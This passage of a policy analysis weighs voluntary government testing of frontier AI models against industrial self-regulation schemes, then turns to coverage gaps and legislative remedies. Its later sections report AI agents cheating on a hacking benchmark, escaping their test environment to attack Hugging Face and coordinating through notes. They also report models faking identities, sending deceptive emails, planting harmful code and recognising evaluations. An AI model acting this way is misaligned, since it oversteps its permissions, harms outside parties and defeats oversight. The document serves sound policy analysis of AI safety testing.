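BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, required applicants to belong to a local branch of the bureau and examined them in more detail. Its better result is weak evidence that strict entry rules keep bad firms out, because it rests on only three untrustworthy sites. The advantage was not statistically significant, and among sites with downloads or sign-up forms the estimate was in the opposite direction. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants and later closed the privacy seal to new ones, so its checks may have been too slow for a large programme.

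TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Those claims don't contradict his figures, because TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy, while SiteAdvisor looked for junk mail and harmful software. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal. Edelman's findings depend on SiteAdvisor's definition of trustworthy, and he disclosed that he sat on its advisory board.

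### The EPA's 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA started the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The EPA first invited the 509 companies with the largest releases, which were responsible for over three-quarters of the total, and eventually invited 10,167. About one in eight (1,294) accepted, but they accounted for 58.8 per cent of releases in 1990.

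*A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, published in *Resources*, explains that participants in the EPA's programme could abandon their pledges without penalty. The EPA offered them public recognition and special awards, but said it would not enforce the law more leniently for them.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry and found that firms had strong incentives to join, including public recognition and the chance to avoid legal liability and the costs of mandatory rules. After correcting for differences between firms that did and did not join, they concluded that participation reduced toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. It also lowered firms' current return on investment but improved their expected long-run profits.

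Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, examined 325 manufacturing firms, 165 of which had joined. They found that firms under closer government scrutiny were more likely to join:

| Average firm | Joined | Did not join |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 34,400 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity-weighted releases, 1990 | 897,000 lb | 116,000 lb |
| Inspections, 1989–90 | 13.5 | 2.6 |
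| Subject to an enforcement action, 1989–90 | 42% | 10% |

The firms that joined released nearly eight times as much as the others, but they also had about seven times as many employees. Releases per employee were similar, at roughly 26 pounds for firms that joined and 23 pounds for the others. The programme therefore attracted big polluters, but they were not necessarily worse run. After allowing for size and other differences, Innes and Sam estimated that an earlier enforcement action raised a firm's probability of joining by about 12 percentage points.

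Innes and Sam concluded that firms joined partly in the hope of gentler treatment, although the EPA had said nobody would get it. The share of participants' plants that inspectors visited in a given year fell from 32.3 to 30.2 per cent after the programme began, while the share for non-participants rose from 25.4 to 28.2 per cent. Firms in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were also more likely to join, which suggests that they wanted to discourage new regulation. But Innes and Sam found no sign that firms joined to attract environmentally minded customers.

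Participants in this sample had reduced their releases by 18.5 per cent between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5 per cent for non-participants. This weakens critics' argument that companies joined because they had already made most of the required cuts. However, the sample includes only manufacturers with published financial data, so it provides little evidence about the small firms that made up most of the companies invited.

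Economists still disagree about whether joining the 33/50 programme reduced pollution. Vidovic and colleagues cite Bi and Khanna (2012), which recorded participation by plant instead of by company, as evidence that voluntary programmes can be effective. They count Vidovic and Khanna (2011), which studied 33/50 as a programme with no specific incentive to take part, among the sceptical studies. (Madhu Khanna worked with Bi and Damon, and Neha Khanna with Vidovic.) Innes and Sam noted that an earlier analysis by Vidovic and Khanna found no effect once it allowed for trends over time. This dispute is about what firms did after joining and does not undermine the evidence on who joined.

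### How AI testing compares

AI testing has some features in common with each programme:

| Feature | Responsible Care, 1990s | TRUSTe, to 2006 | 33/50, 1991–95 | Government AI testing, to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 130 to 160 firms | About 1,550 sites | 1,294 firms | Five developers with known US agreements |
| Public sign of taking part | Association membership | Seal on the website | EPA recognition and awards | Announced agreements, no seal |
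| Who checks | The firm itself | Mostly the applicant, with some review | The firm reports its emissions by law | Government evaluators |
| Published results | Emissions register | Complaint reports | Emissions register | A selection |
| Expulsion | Possible, not used by 2000 | Two revocations in ten years | None | None known |
| Threat of regulation | Strong after Bhopal | Possible federal privacy rules | Existing inspections and liability | Rose in 2024 and 2026 |

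It was a problem that bad firms joined Responsible Care and TRUSTe because they gained respectability without much scrutiny. King and Lenox found that dirtier firms joined Responsible Care, which would count as advantageous selection if the programme had inspected their factories.

The warning about cover still applies when the public learns that a test took place but not what it found, as happened with OpenAI's o1 system card. By Edelman's condition, an announcement that a government tested a model should reassure customers only if safe models are more likely than dangerous ones to receive one. The institutes publish too few results for outsiders to judge whether they are. CAISI has one advantage over TRUSTe, because it doesn't depend on fees from developers it approves.

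The evidence on regulatory threat applies best to AI testing. Firms were more likely to join 33/50 when they had more to fear from inspectors, and AI developers similarly signed agreements on two occasions when binding rules looked more likely. But a chemical company could see how often inspectors had visited and how much pollution it released, whereas a developer that underestimates its model's risks may not expect trouble.

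None of these studies measured overconfidence. They compared what firms did with how much they polluted or how safe their websites were, and did not record what managers believed about their own risks. Dirtier firms' joining Responsible Care is therefore not evidence against the unilateralist's curse, because those firms may have known they were dirty and wanted the protection.

The 33/50 programme could also succeed with many firms absent. Total pollution is the sum of each firm's toxic releases, so a programme that reached one firm in eight could still cover more than half of it. In AI, by contrast, a single untested model might cause most of the harm.

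Nuclear power is a closer match to frontier AI in its number of firms. King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear plant operators inspect one another. They cited the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Fewer companies took part than in Responsible Care, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish an operator that ignored INPO. INPO twice gave its assessments to the commission, which then inspected the plants and in one case ordered a shutdown.

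AI testing involves few firms but does not meet the other two conditions. Developers compete intensely, and no regulator routinely acts on the findings of the American or British institute. Even the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic followed a report from Amazon's researchers. King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes need impartial evaluation of their members as well as outside pressure. Government institutes can supply the evaluation, at least for the models they receive.

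Public attention may also work differently. If Responsible Care's non-members improved faster because campaigners concentrated on them, pressure on firms outside a programme can change their behaviour. Meta faced some of this attention in June 2026. But outsiders could see which chemicals firms released whether or not they were members, so they could check whether the pressure worked.

That public register also let King and Lenox compare members with non-members. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. No register holds comparable test results for every frontier model.

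## The cases compared, and how much of the frontier is tested

No public register lists which frontier models governments have tested, so the table below relies on system cards, company statements and press reports. It covers twelve releases by five developers between June and October 2026. It leaves out some of those developers' other releases, as well as xAI, Microsoft, Mistral, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a model's absence from the table does not mean it went untested.

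| Developer and model | First release, 2026 | Government access before release | Known government test afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes, UK AISI and US testers, according to Anthropic | UK AISI, July |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 | 26 June | Unclear; OpenAI showed officials what it could do | UK AISI, July |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | No public record | None known |
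| Moonshot: Kimi K3 | 16 July | No | UK AISI and CAISI, within a week |
| Google: 3.5 Flash Cyber | July | Yes, according to Google | None known |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | No public record | None known |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.1 | By 9 September | Yes, US bodies, but not UK AISI | None known |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes, UK AISI | None known |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | Unclear | None known |
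| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Unclear | None known |
| Meta: Muse Wonder | October | No public record | None known |
| Meta: Muse Spark Open | 15 October | No public record | None known |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 count as one release because they share an underlying model, and so do Sol and Luna because OpenAI launched them together. An entry is "unclear" if the government had some contact with the developer about the model but nobody has confirmed a test before launch. For example, UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, so the test could have come before or after.

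It is also unclear whether a government tested Sol and Luna. The appendix describing them in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions no government test, but OpenAI could have left one out.

### Models withheld from Britain in September

Three of the September entries reflect a disagreement over which government should test first. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that American bodies did receive the model. The White House then reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna from the British institute until the United States had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026)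 quoted the reason as "Because they're American companies".

The hold seems to have been short. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on 12 October that the institute would keep its pre-release access to models. This promise about future models will be easier to judge once new system cards list British tests.

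Politics explains these gaps better than concealment does. A company hiding bad results would probably not have shown Mythos 5.1 to the US government, which had forced Anthropic to take two models offline three months earlier. It is less certain that the White House caused Anthropic's first omission, because the reported request concerned later models.

The request had a downside even if the Americans tested all of these models thoroughly, because two institutes can catch each other's mistakes. UK AISI is known to have had access to only two of the twelve releases (17 per cent) before launch.

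### Three ways to count coverage

Government bodies had access to four of the twelve releases before launch. One, Kimi K3, reached evaluators only after launch. The other seven are unclear or have no public record, and how they are counted affects the result more than anything else. One option is to leave them out. The most cautious is to count them all as untested, and the most generous is to assume that governments secretly tested them all.

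| Coverage before release | Clear cases only | Unclear and missing records count as untested | Unclear and missing records count as tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Developers with at least one tested release | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Releases, with leading models counted three times | 10 of 11 (91%) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 21 of 22 (95%) |

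The 80 per cent in the first row is misleading because developers and governments are more likely to announce a test than the lack of one. The true figure for these releases is between 33 and 92 per cent. It is probably nearer the bottom, since four of the seven releases that may or may not have been tested are Meta's, and Meta had no known testing agreement.

Coverage looks better when measured by signed agreements. Five of the ten developers named above have agreements with CAISI, and all five are among the six American ones. But OpenAI has had an agreement for the whole period, and only one of its three releases in the table has a confirmed government test before launch.

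The last row gives extra weight to the five releases that were probably the most capable: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, GPT-5.6, Mythos 5.1, Astra and Opus 5.5. This choice is a judgment, and so is counting them three times. If each leading release counts w times and every doubtful release counts as untested, coverage is

(3w + 1) / (5w + 7).

With w = 1 this gives the original 33 per cent, and with w = 3 it gives 45 per cent. The figure cannot exceed 60 per cent, however large w is, because governments are known to have had access to only three of the five leading releases before launch.

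Governments therefore seem to have tested the strongest public models more often than the weaker ones, with three of the five leading releases tested and one of the seven weaker ones. This would be advantageous selection, at least by capability. But the sample is small, and four releases picked at random from the twelve would include at least three of the leading five about 15 per cent of the time. The pattern also depends heavily on Meta, which accounts for four of the seven weaker releases.

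### Cheaper models in the same family

Weighting by capability can hide risks in weaker models. Sol is OpenAI's lower-cost alternative to Astra, and Luna is its fastest and cheapest model. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical for hacking, its highest category, and the other two as High. It published some results that allow a comparison:

| OpenAI's own tests | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for recently disclosed browser flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
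| Attempts at severe biological misuse refused | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Followed improper instructions planted on a message board | 0% | 11% | 0% |

The first row supports testing Astra first. For the second, OpenAI tested the models without the extra filters that protect the public versions, and measured how often each refused requests written to get around its training. Sol and Luna refused less often than Astra, and both scored about 50 per cent on practical virology problems, well above the 31 per cent that OpenAI treats as an indicator of high capability. So someone seeking help with a virus might do better with Luna than with Astra, if they could get past the filters.

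OpenAI gave Sol and Luna the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. A government test of Astra might reveal weaknesses that all three models share, but it would not measure how well the cheaper Sol and Luna resist an attack. Cheap models usually have many users, so even a low failure rate could produce many failures.

### What "tested" means for Astra

A "yes" in the table can stand for very different amounts of testing. Astra has one of the better public records, so it is a useful example of what a "yes" omits.

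UK AISI based a new test on recent cases in which AI models had attacked real open-source software projects. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra carried out malicious actions against targets outside the exercise. It sometimes invented identities, or made useful contributions to a project to win its developers' trust before submitting harmful code.

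When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. The difference suggests that Astra mostly follows clear rules but often oversteps limits that its instructions leave vague. UK AISI also found that Astra frequently considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are fake, the result is much less alarming. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the findings.

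Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. In 41 per cent of samples at one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation, compared with 28 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave, because the testing was so short and Astra so often mentioned that it might be under evaluation. A yes in the table therefore doesn't mean that the evaluators reached a firm conclusion.

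A model's safeguards can greatly change its test results. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme relaxes Astra's refusals for verified security professionals doing defensive work. On a set of tasks that involved writing a trial exploit for a vulnerability, Astra completed 2.4 per cent with its normal safeguards and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue.

The first row of the table has a different gap. Anthropic's account of the pre-launch testing concerned Fable 5's safeguards. In July, a month after the release, UK AISI tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and important cyber safeguards switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, Nolan reported, including creating fake GitHub accounts and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, not 19 separate incidents, and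 it began building stronger network controls.

Those tests showed evaluators the danger much more clearly than a test of the filters would have, but the tests also put outsiders at risk. An institute that asks for fuller access has to show that it can contain what it tests. The incident gives hesitant developers a more credible reason to limit access.

Evaluators may also leave some kinds of risk unexamined. The voluntary American framework tests models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), so a model could pass through it without anyone checking its knowledge of biology. UK AISI likewise said that its work on Astra covered only a small range of undesirable behaviour.

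If each of the twelve releases should be tested for hacking, biology and chemistry, safeguards, and unauthorised actions, full coverage would take 48 tests. If evaluators ran two of these tests on each of the four releases that governments had in advance, they would have done 8 of the 48, or 17 per cent. That is half the 33 per cent coverage suggested by counting releases. Two tests per release is a guess, because nobody publishes a full list.

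### Use inside the company, and the Hugging Face incident

The count also leaves out internal deployment. An accident during that period doesn't depend on whether the developer later submits the model for testing.

OpenAI had such an accident in July 2026. It was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text, called a flag, as proof. The agents, some of which were running an unreleased model, broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models were trying to cheat on the evaluation.

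The trouble had been building for about two months, since early May, according to an account of a conference talk by OpenAI researchers Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, relayed by Nolan. Agents struggling with their assigned tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. This grew into a kind of message board, where they shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

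OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that Astra was not involved, and that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products at the time would have prevented the attack. OpenAI bases the second claim on its own testing after the event. If that claim is right, the version available to customers was safer than the one inside the company, and a government test of the customer version would have missed the problem.

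After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work with software tools and required the model to pass behavioural tests before staff could use it widely. These changes are substantial, but OpenAI designed them itself and judged whether Astra had passed the tests.

OpenAI also wrote a new test by taking some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planting a second flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system 55 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. The result is reassuring about Astra, though OpenAI cautions that it covers only two planted services in unusually difficult exercises. It also shows that OpenAI had a public model with a strong tendency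 to cheat this way and developed a test for it only after a real attack.

CAISI has tested some unreleased models, according to NIST. But a test of the model alone might not have revealed the danger, which came from many agents working together over weeks on a network they could escape. Evaluators would also have had to examine how OpenAI ran its experiments.

The American framework would probably not have helped either, because its reported limit on employees' access to a model applies only during the government's review. If a company used a model internally for 120 days before launch and submitted it for the last 30, the limit would cover a quarter of that time. If the company never released the model, the limit would cover none of its internal use.

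The strongest models may now spend longer in that position. In November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about unreleased models. According to Business Today's summary of the report, *'Stop training new models'*, those models are far more capable than the public ones, and some employees wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Outsiders cannot check these claims because the sources were mostly anonymous. But Anthropic did not dismiss the worry. Its spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported.

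Counting untested, unreleased models lowers coverage. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each have one unreleased model that belongs with the leading ones, and no government has tested either. Cautious coverage weighted by capability then falls from 10 of 22 to 10 of 28, or 36 per cent. CAISI may have tested one or both, but the public would probably not know.

### Sorting the cases by reason

The main cases fit the four reasons for staying out (overconfidence, concealment, cost or politics, and exclusion) with very different degrees of certainty.

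| Case | Reason that fits best | Did the riskier models go untested? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in Britain, spring 2024 | Practical or political | Unknown |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested after release, 2025 | Haste, perhaps with overconfidence | Unknown |
| xAI's Grok 4, no known government test, 2025 | Possibly overconfidence | Possibly |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signing late in the United States | Political | Unknown |
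| Meta's Muse models, June to October 2026 | Overconfidence or unsettled terms | Possibly, in biology |
| Open-weight models left out of the American framework | Exclusion | Probably, in biology |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models kept from Britain, September 2026 | Political | Unlikely, if US tests were thorough |
| Unreleased models used inside companies | Exclusion, through timing | Probably |
| Leading public models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Mostly took part | No, they were tested more often |

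The clearest gaps in testing arise when rules make some models ineligible or evaluators come in too late. These gaps can have the same effect as adverse selection if the excluded models are more dangerous than the ones evaluators see, though they aren't adverse selection in the strict sense. Unreleased models are the most likely example, because they are often more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards.

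The selection looks most favourable among OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models. OpenAI called Astra its most dangerous model for hacking and let UK AISI test it, and a testing programme should cover such models. More polluting chemical firms were similarly more likely to join Responsible Care, but taking part gave OpenAI less cover because Astra's system card includes UK AISI's unflattering findings. Astra's case is weak evidence that developers seek testing because a model worries them, since OpenAI had also let governments test earlier, less dangerous models.

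None of the cases is proven concealment. Meta, xAI and OpenAI have all published results that made their models look bad, although each could have held back something worse. A developer that successfully hid a dangerous result would leave little for outsiders to find, so the lack of proven cases is only mildly reassuring.

Overconfidence is harder to rule out. Developers' published ratings don't help much, because they describe a model's risk before safeguards are applied. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for hacking and submitted it for government testing. Meta rated Muse Spark 1.1 as probably "high risk", but no government is known to have tested it. Meta's rating wasn't low, but Meta could still have been overconfident about how much risk remained with safeguards on. Every developer that releases a model has judged that remaining risk acceptable.

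The best evidence of overconfidence comes from a developer that took part in voluntary testing. OpenAI wrongly thought it had contained its agents. It had signed an agreement with CAISI two years earlier, but that did not correct the mistake, which was about something the evaluators were not examining.

Nobody has published independent test results for Meta's or xAI's models alongside what the developer had expected the tests to find. An institute could test Muse Spark Open now because anyone can download it, but Meta would still have to disclose its expectations for the two to be compared.

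## Ways to bring in those who stay out

Different remedies for the gaps in voluntary testing reach different developers. An overconfident developer does not respond to threats about flaws it thinks its model lacks, while a developer put off by the terms of testing might respond to better terms. The table gives a rough judgment of each remedy.

| Remedy | Overconfident | Hiding bad results | Put off by cost or politics | Excluded by the rules |
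|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing | Yes | Yes, if someone can act on the result | Yes | Only if the law covers the model |
| Private audit | In part | In part, if the auditor is independent | Mostly | Possibly |
| Public list of tests | A little | Yes, through embarrassment | In part | No, but it exposes the gap |
| Purchasing conditions | Yes, if it sells to the government | In part | Yes, if it sells to the government | No |
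| Agreement to wait for a test | Yes, if it signs early | Yes, if it signs early | Yes | Only if it can join |

### Compulsory testing in Europe and the United States

The European Union already has compulsory powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

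The European Commission can evaluate a model when a developer's documents leave doubt about compliance, or when it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. These powers do not require a test before every release. But the Commission chooses which models to examine, so a developer's confidence in its own model has much less effect on whether that model is tested.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and open-weight models above that threshold are not exempt. A Chinese developer that offers such a model in Europe therefore has duties there that the American framework does not impose. But if the developer ignored the European Commission, a fine might be hard to collect, and Europeans could still download the weights.

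No American federal law requires a government test before release. One of the main proposals in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. Under the bill, a developer's duties grow with its size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

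| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks by the time of release |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed private verifier, which can see internal records at any time |

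Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's release or its use inside the company. The bill would therefore cover internal deployment, which voluntary testing mostly misses. It would also cover some open models, because a developer would have to publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified model, and publishing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification.

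The bill does not require a government test, however, and its tiers depend more on money than on danger. A company that trained a dangerous model on a smaller budget would have to publish a report, but the report could contain only what the company knew. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation, more of those models would fall outside the law until Congress changed it.

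The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November, is closer to compulsory pre-deployment testing. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first release and after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, or possibly 60, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before launch, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

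That would reach an overconfident developer, unless the regulations relied on the developer to judge whether its model was covered. It would apparently miss a model that never left the company. A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a similar gap. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, but only for systems that a company offers to others, and not for incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore questioned whether it would cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

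These bills are unlikely to become law. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto it (National Law Review, *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*). The Democrats would need four Republican senators to pass a bill and eleven to override a veto. The administration has also opposed state legislation. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that a Republican's AI safety bill was "unfixable", and the bill died (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

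Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. She published a new summary on 19 November, but a week later there was still no new text. Obernolte hopes to pass a bill from the summer before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

Some developers have themselves asked for compulsory testing. OpenAI has called for compulsory evaluations but does not want releases to require government approval. Amodei's proposal for compulsory reviews would also cover the open-weight models that the American framework excludes.

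### The five developers under new rules

In the worked example, five developers each have a system whose true value is −1, and a developer skips a perfect test only if it estimates the value at above +1. Changing who must test, or how sure a developer has to be before it skips, gives these results:

| Arrangement | Probability of at least one bad release |
|---|---|
| Voluntary testing, as in the original example | 10.9% |
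| Compulsory for all five | 0% |
| Compulsory for all five, but developers ignore one bad result in ten | 7.7% |
| Compulsory for four, and the fifth cannot get a test | 15.9% |
| Compulsory for four, and the fifth may volunteer but skips above +1 | 2.3% |
| A norm under which all five skip only above +1.5 | 3.1% |
| The same norm, but the fifth developer ignores it and skips above +0.5 | 9.0% |

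The third row represents OpenAI's proposal, in which the government tests models but cannot block a release. This works well for an honestly overconfident developer, which learns of the danger from a bad result and holds back, but badly for one that already knew. If developers ignored more than one bad result in seven, compulsory testing without enforcement would do no better than the voluntary programme in the first row. That comparison favours the voluntary programme because it assumes that volunteers always heed bad results. If volunteers ignored them just as often, compulsory testing would always do better.

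A compulsory rule that excludes one developer from testing does worse than a voluntary programme open to everyone. The excluded developer has no test to correct its error, so it releases its system whenever that error is large enough. Letting it volunteer reduces the probability of such a release from 15.9 to 2.3 per cent. A law that exempts open-weight models, or models below a spending threshold, should therefore still give their developers a right to ask for a test.

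The last two rows describe a norm instead of a law, under which developers subtract half a unit from their own estimates before deciding whether they can skip testing. If every developer did this, the probability of a bad release would fall by more than two-thirds, and nobody would need to identify the overconfident developers. But the developer that most needs the correction may also be the least likely to make it. If one bold developer ignores the norm, the probability is 9.0 per cent, and most of that comes from that developer.

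### Private auditors

The Trump administration prefers auditors that the companies hire themselves. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed its accord of 29 September 2026, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises internal controls on its models' dangerous abilities, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to check them independently, and a board committee to oversee all of this.

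The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reported that the signatories had announced no way to enforce it. At the 3 December meeting, the companies said they would aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA).

The accord brings in companies that government testing has not covered. Meta and Nvidia signed it, although neither has a known agreement with CAISI. Microsoft has one but did not sign the accord. The accord's controls also apply during training, so an auditor could examine an unreleased model. A good auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment could not contain its agents.

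The auditor, however, assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". Filters can work as intended on a model that contains more knowledge about viruses than its developer realises. Detecting that knowledge requires testing the model with the filters off, and sometimes requires classified information. Gottheimer argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

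The companies may also choose lenient auditors. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. An auditor that depends on fees from the companies it audits would have the same reason to be lenient as TRUSTe, the website seal company. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by licensing verifiers, requiring them to show that they are independent of the industry, and revoking the licences of those that fail, but developers would still hire the verifiers.

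Some consequences could follow even without a law. The law firm Arnold & Porter warned in its briefing *What's In A Name?* (2026) that a company breaking its public promises could face claims of deceptive practices or, if it is publicly traded, of misleading investors. The accord's standards could also spread into contracts, insurance policies and courts' views of reasonable care. That would put some pressure on companies that did not sign, but it would probably take years.

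An Illinois law, SB 315, will make audits compulsory from 2028, including for developers that would not hire an auditor voluntarily. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would block states from imposing such audit requirements, and Trahan's office named the Illinois law as one of the laws the bill targeted. Her newer version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so the Illinois audits might survive.

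Annual audits, such as those the FRONTIER Act would create for large developers, are also slow compared with how often the industry releases models. Meta released at least six language models in under four months in 2026. An annual audit could find a bad process and improve later releases, but most of the models would already be public by then.

### Publishing dates, buying conditions and waiting together

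Governments could learn more about who stays out by publishing a list of tests. For each new model, the list would give the date an institute received it, its release date, and whether evaluators could switch off its safeguards. It would also record requests that developers turned down. The British parliamentarians who wrote to Google DeepMind asked for part of this information. The registry in the FRONTIER Act would be less useful because it would list developers, and a developer can submit one model and withhold the next.

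A public list of which developers gave access for testing, when they gave it and whether the results were published would put the most pressure on developers that hide bad results or give late access, because customers and journalists could see what they had done. It would also help if the list distinguished developers that refused testing from those an institute never asked. Developers might refuse to cooperate if the list embarrassed them, so an institute would do best to agree on the rules with all of them before publishing anything.

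An overconfident developer would care about the list only if its customers did. The list could also mislead customers if it gave dates but no results.

Purchasing conditions can persuade an overconfident developer to submit its model, because losing a contract costs the same whether or not the model is dangerous. In the earlier calculation, submitting a model delayed its release by a day, so a developer certain that its model was safe would submit only if refusing cost more than the delay. For a model that earns $10 million a day, the threat of losing more than $10 million in government business would be enough. If every strong model had to wait another 13 days after submission, as GPT-5.6 did, that threshold would rise to $140 million. Governments could therefore make purchasing conditions more effective by testing faster.

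A purchasing rule gives the government no leverage over a developer that does not sell to it. The China FIREWALL Act, a bill from Gottheimer and Representative Nick LaLota, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The bill might protect agencies, but because it excludes models by origin, Chinese developers would gain nothing by submitting theirs for testing. A rule that accepted any model that passed a test would give Moonshot or Alibaba at least a small reason to take part.

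OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules also includes a purchasing condition. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that this condition, like the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depends on methods that do not yet exist. A government cannot sensibly choose between two companies using test results it cannot compare. It could start with a simpler condition, though, and buy only from developers that had given a government testing institute access before release.

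Developers could also agree among themselves that none will release a frontier model until an institute has tested it. Amodei has already urged the industry to slow the pace of frontier development. With a shared promise, a developer that delayed its launch for testing would not lose customers to a rival in the meantime. This should help most with developers that skip testing for commercial reasons, as Google may have done when it rushed to release Gemini 2.5 Pro.

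A promise to submit a model for testing works best if the developer makes it before training begins. A developer deciding whether to submit a finished model already has an opinion of it, and perhaps some bad results. If it promises in advance to submit whatever it builds, neither can affect the decision. Similarly, insurers get a more balanced group of customers when people join before they know whether they are ill. The American testing agreements are not known to include such a promise.

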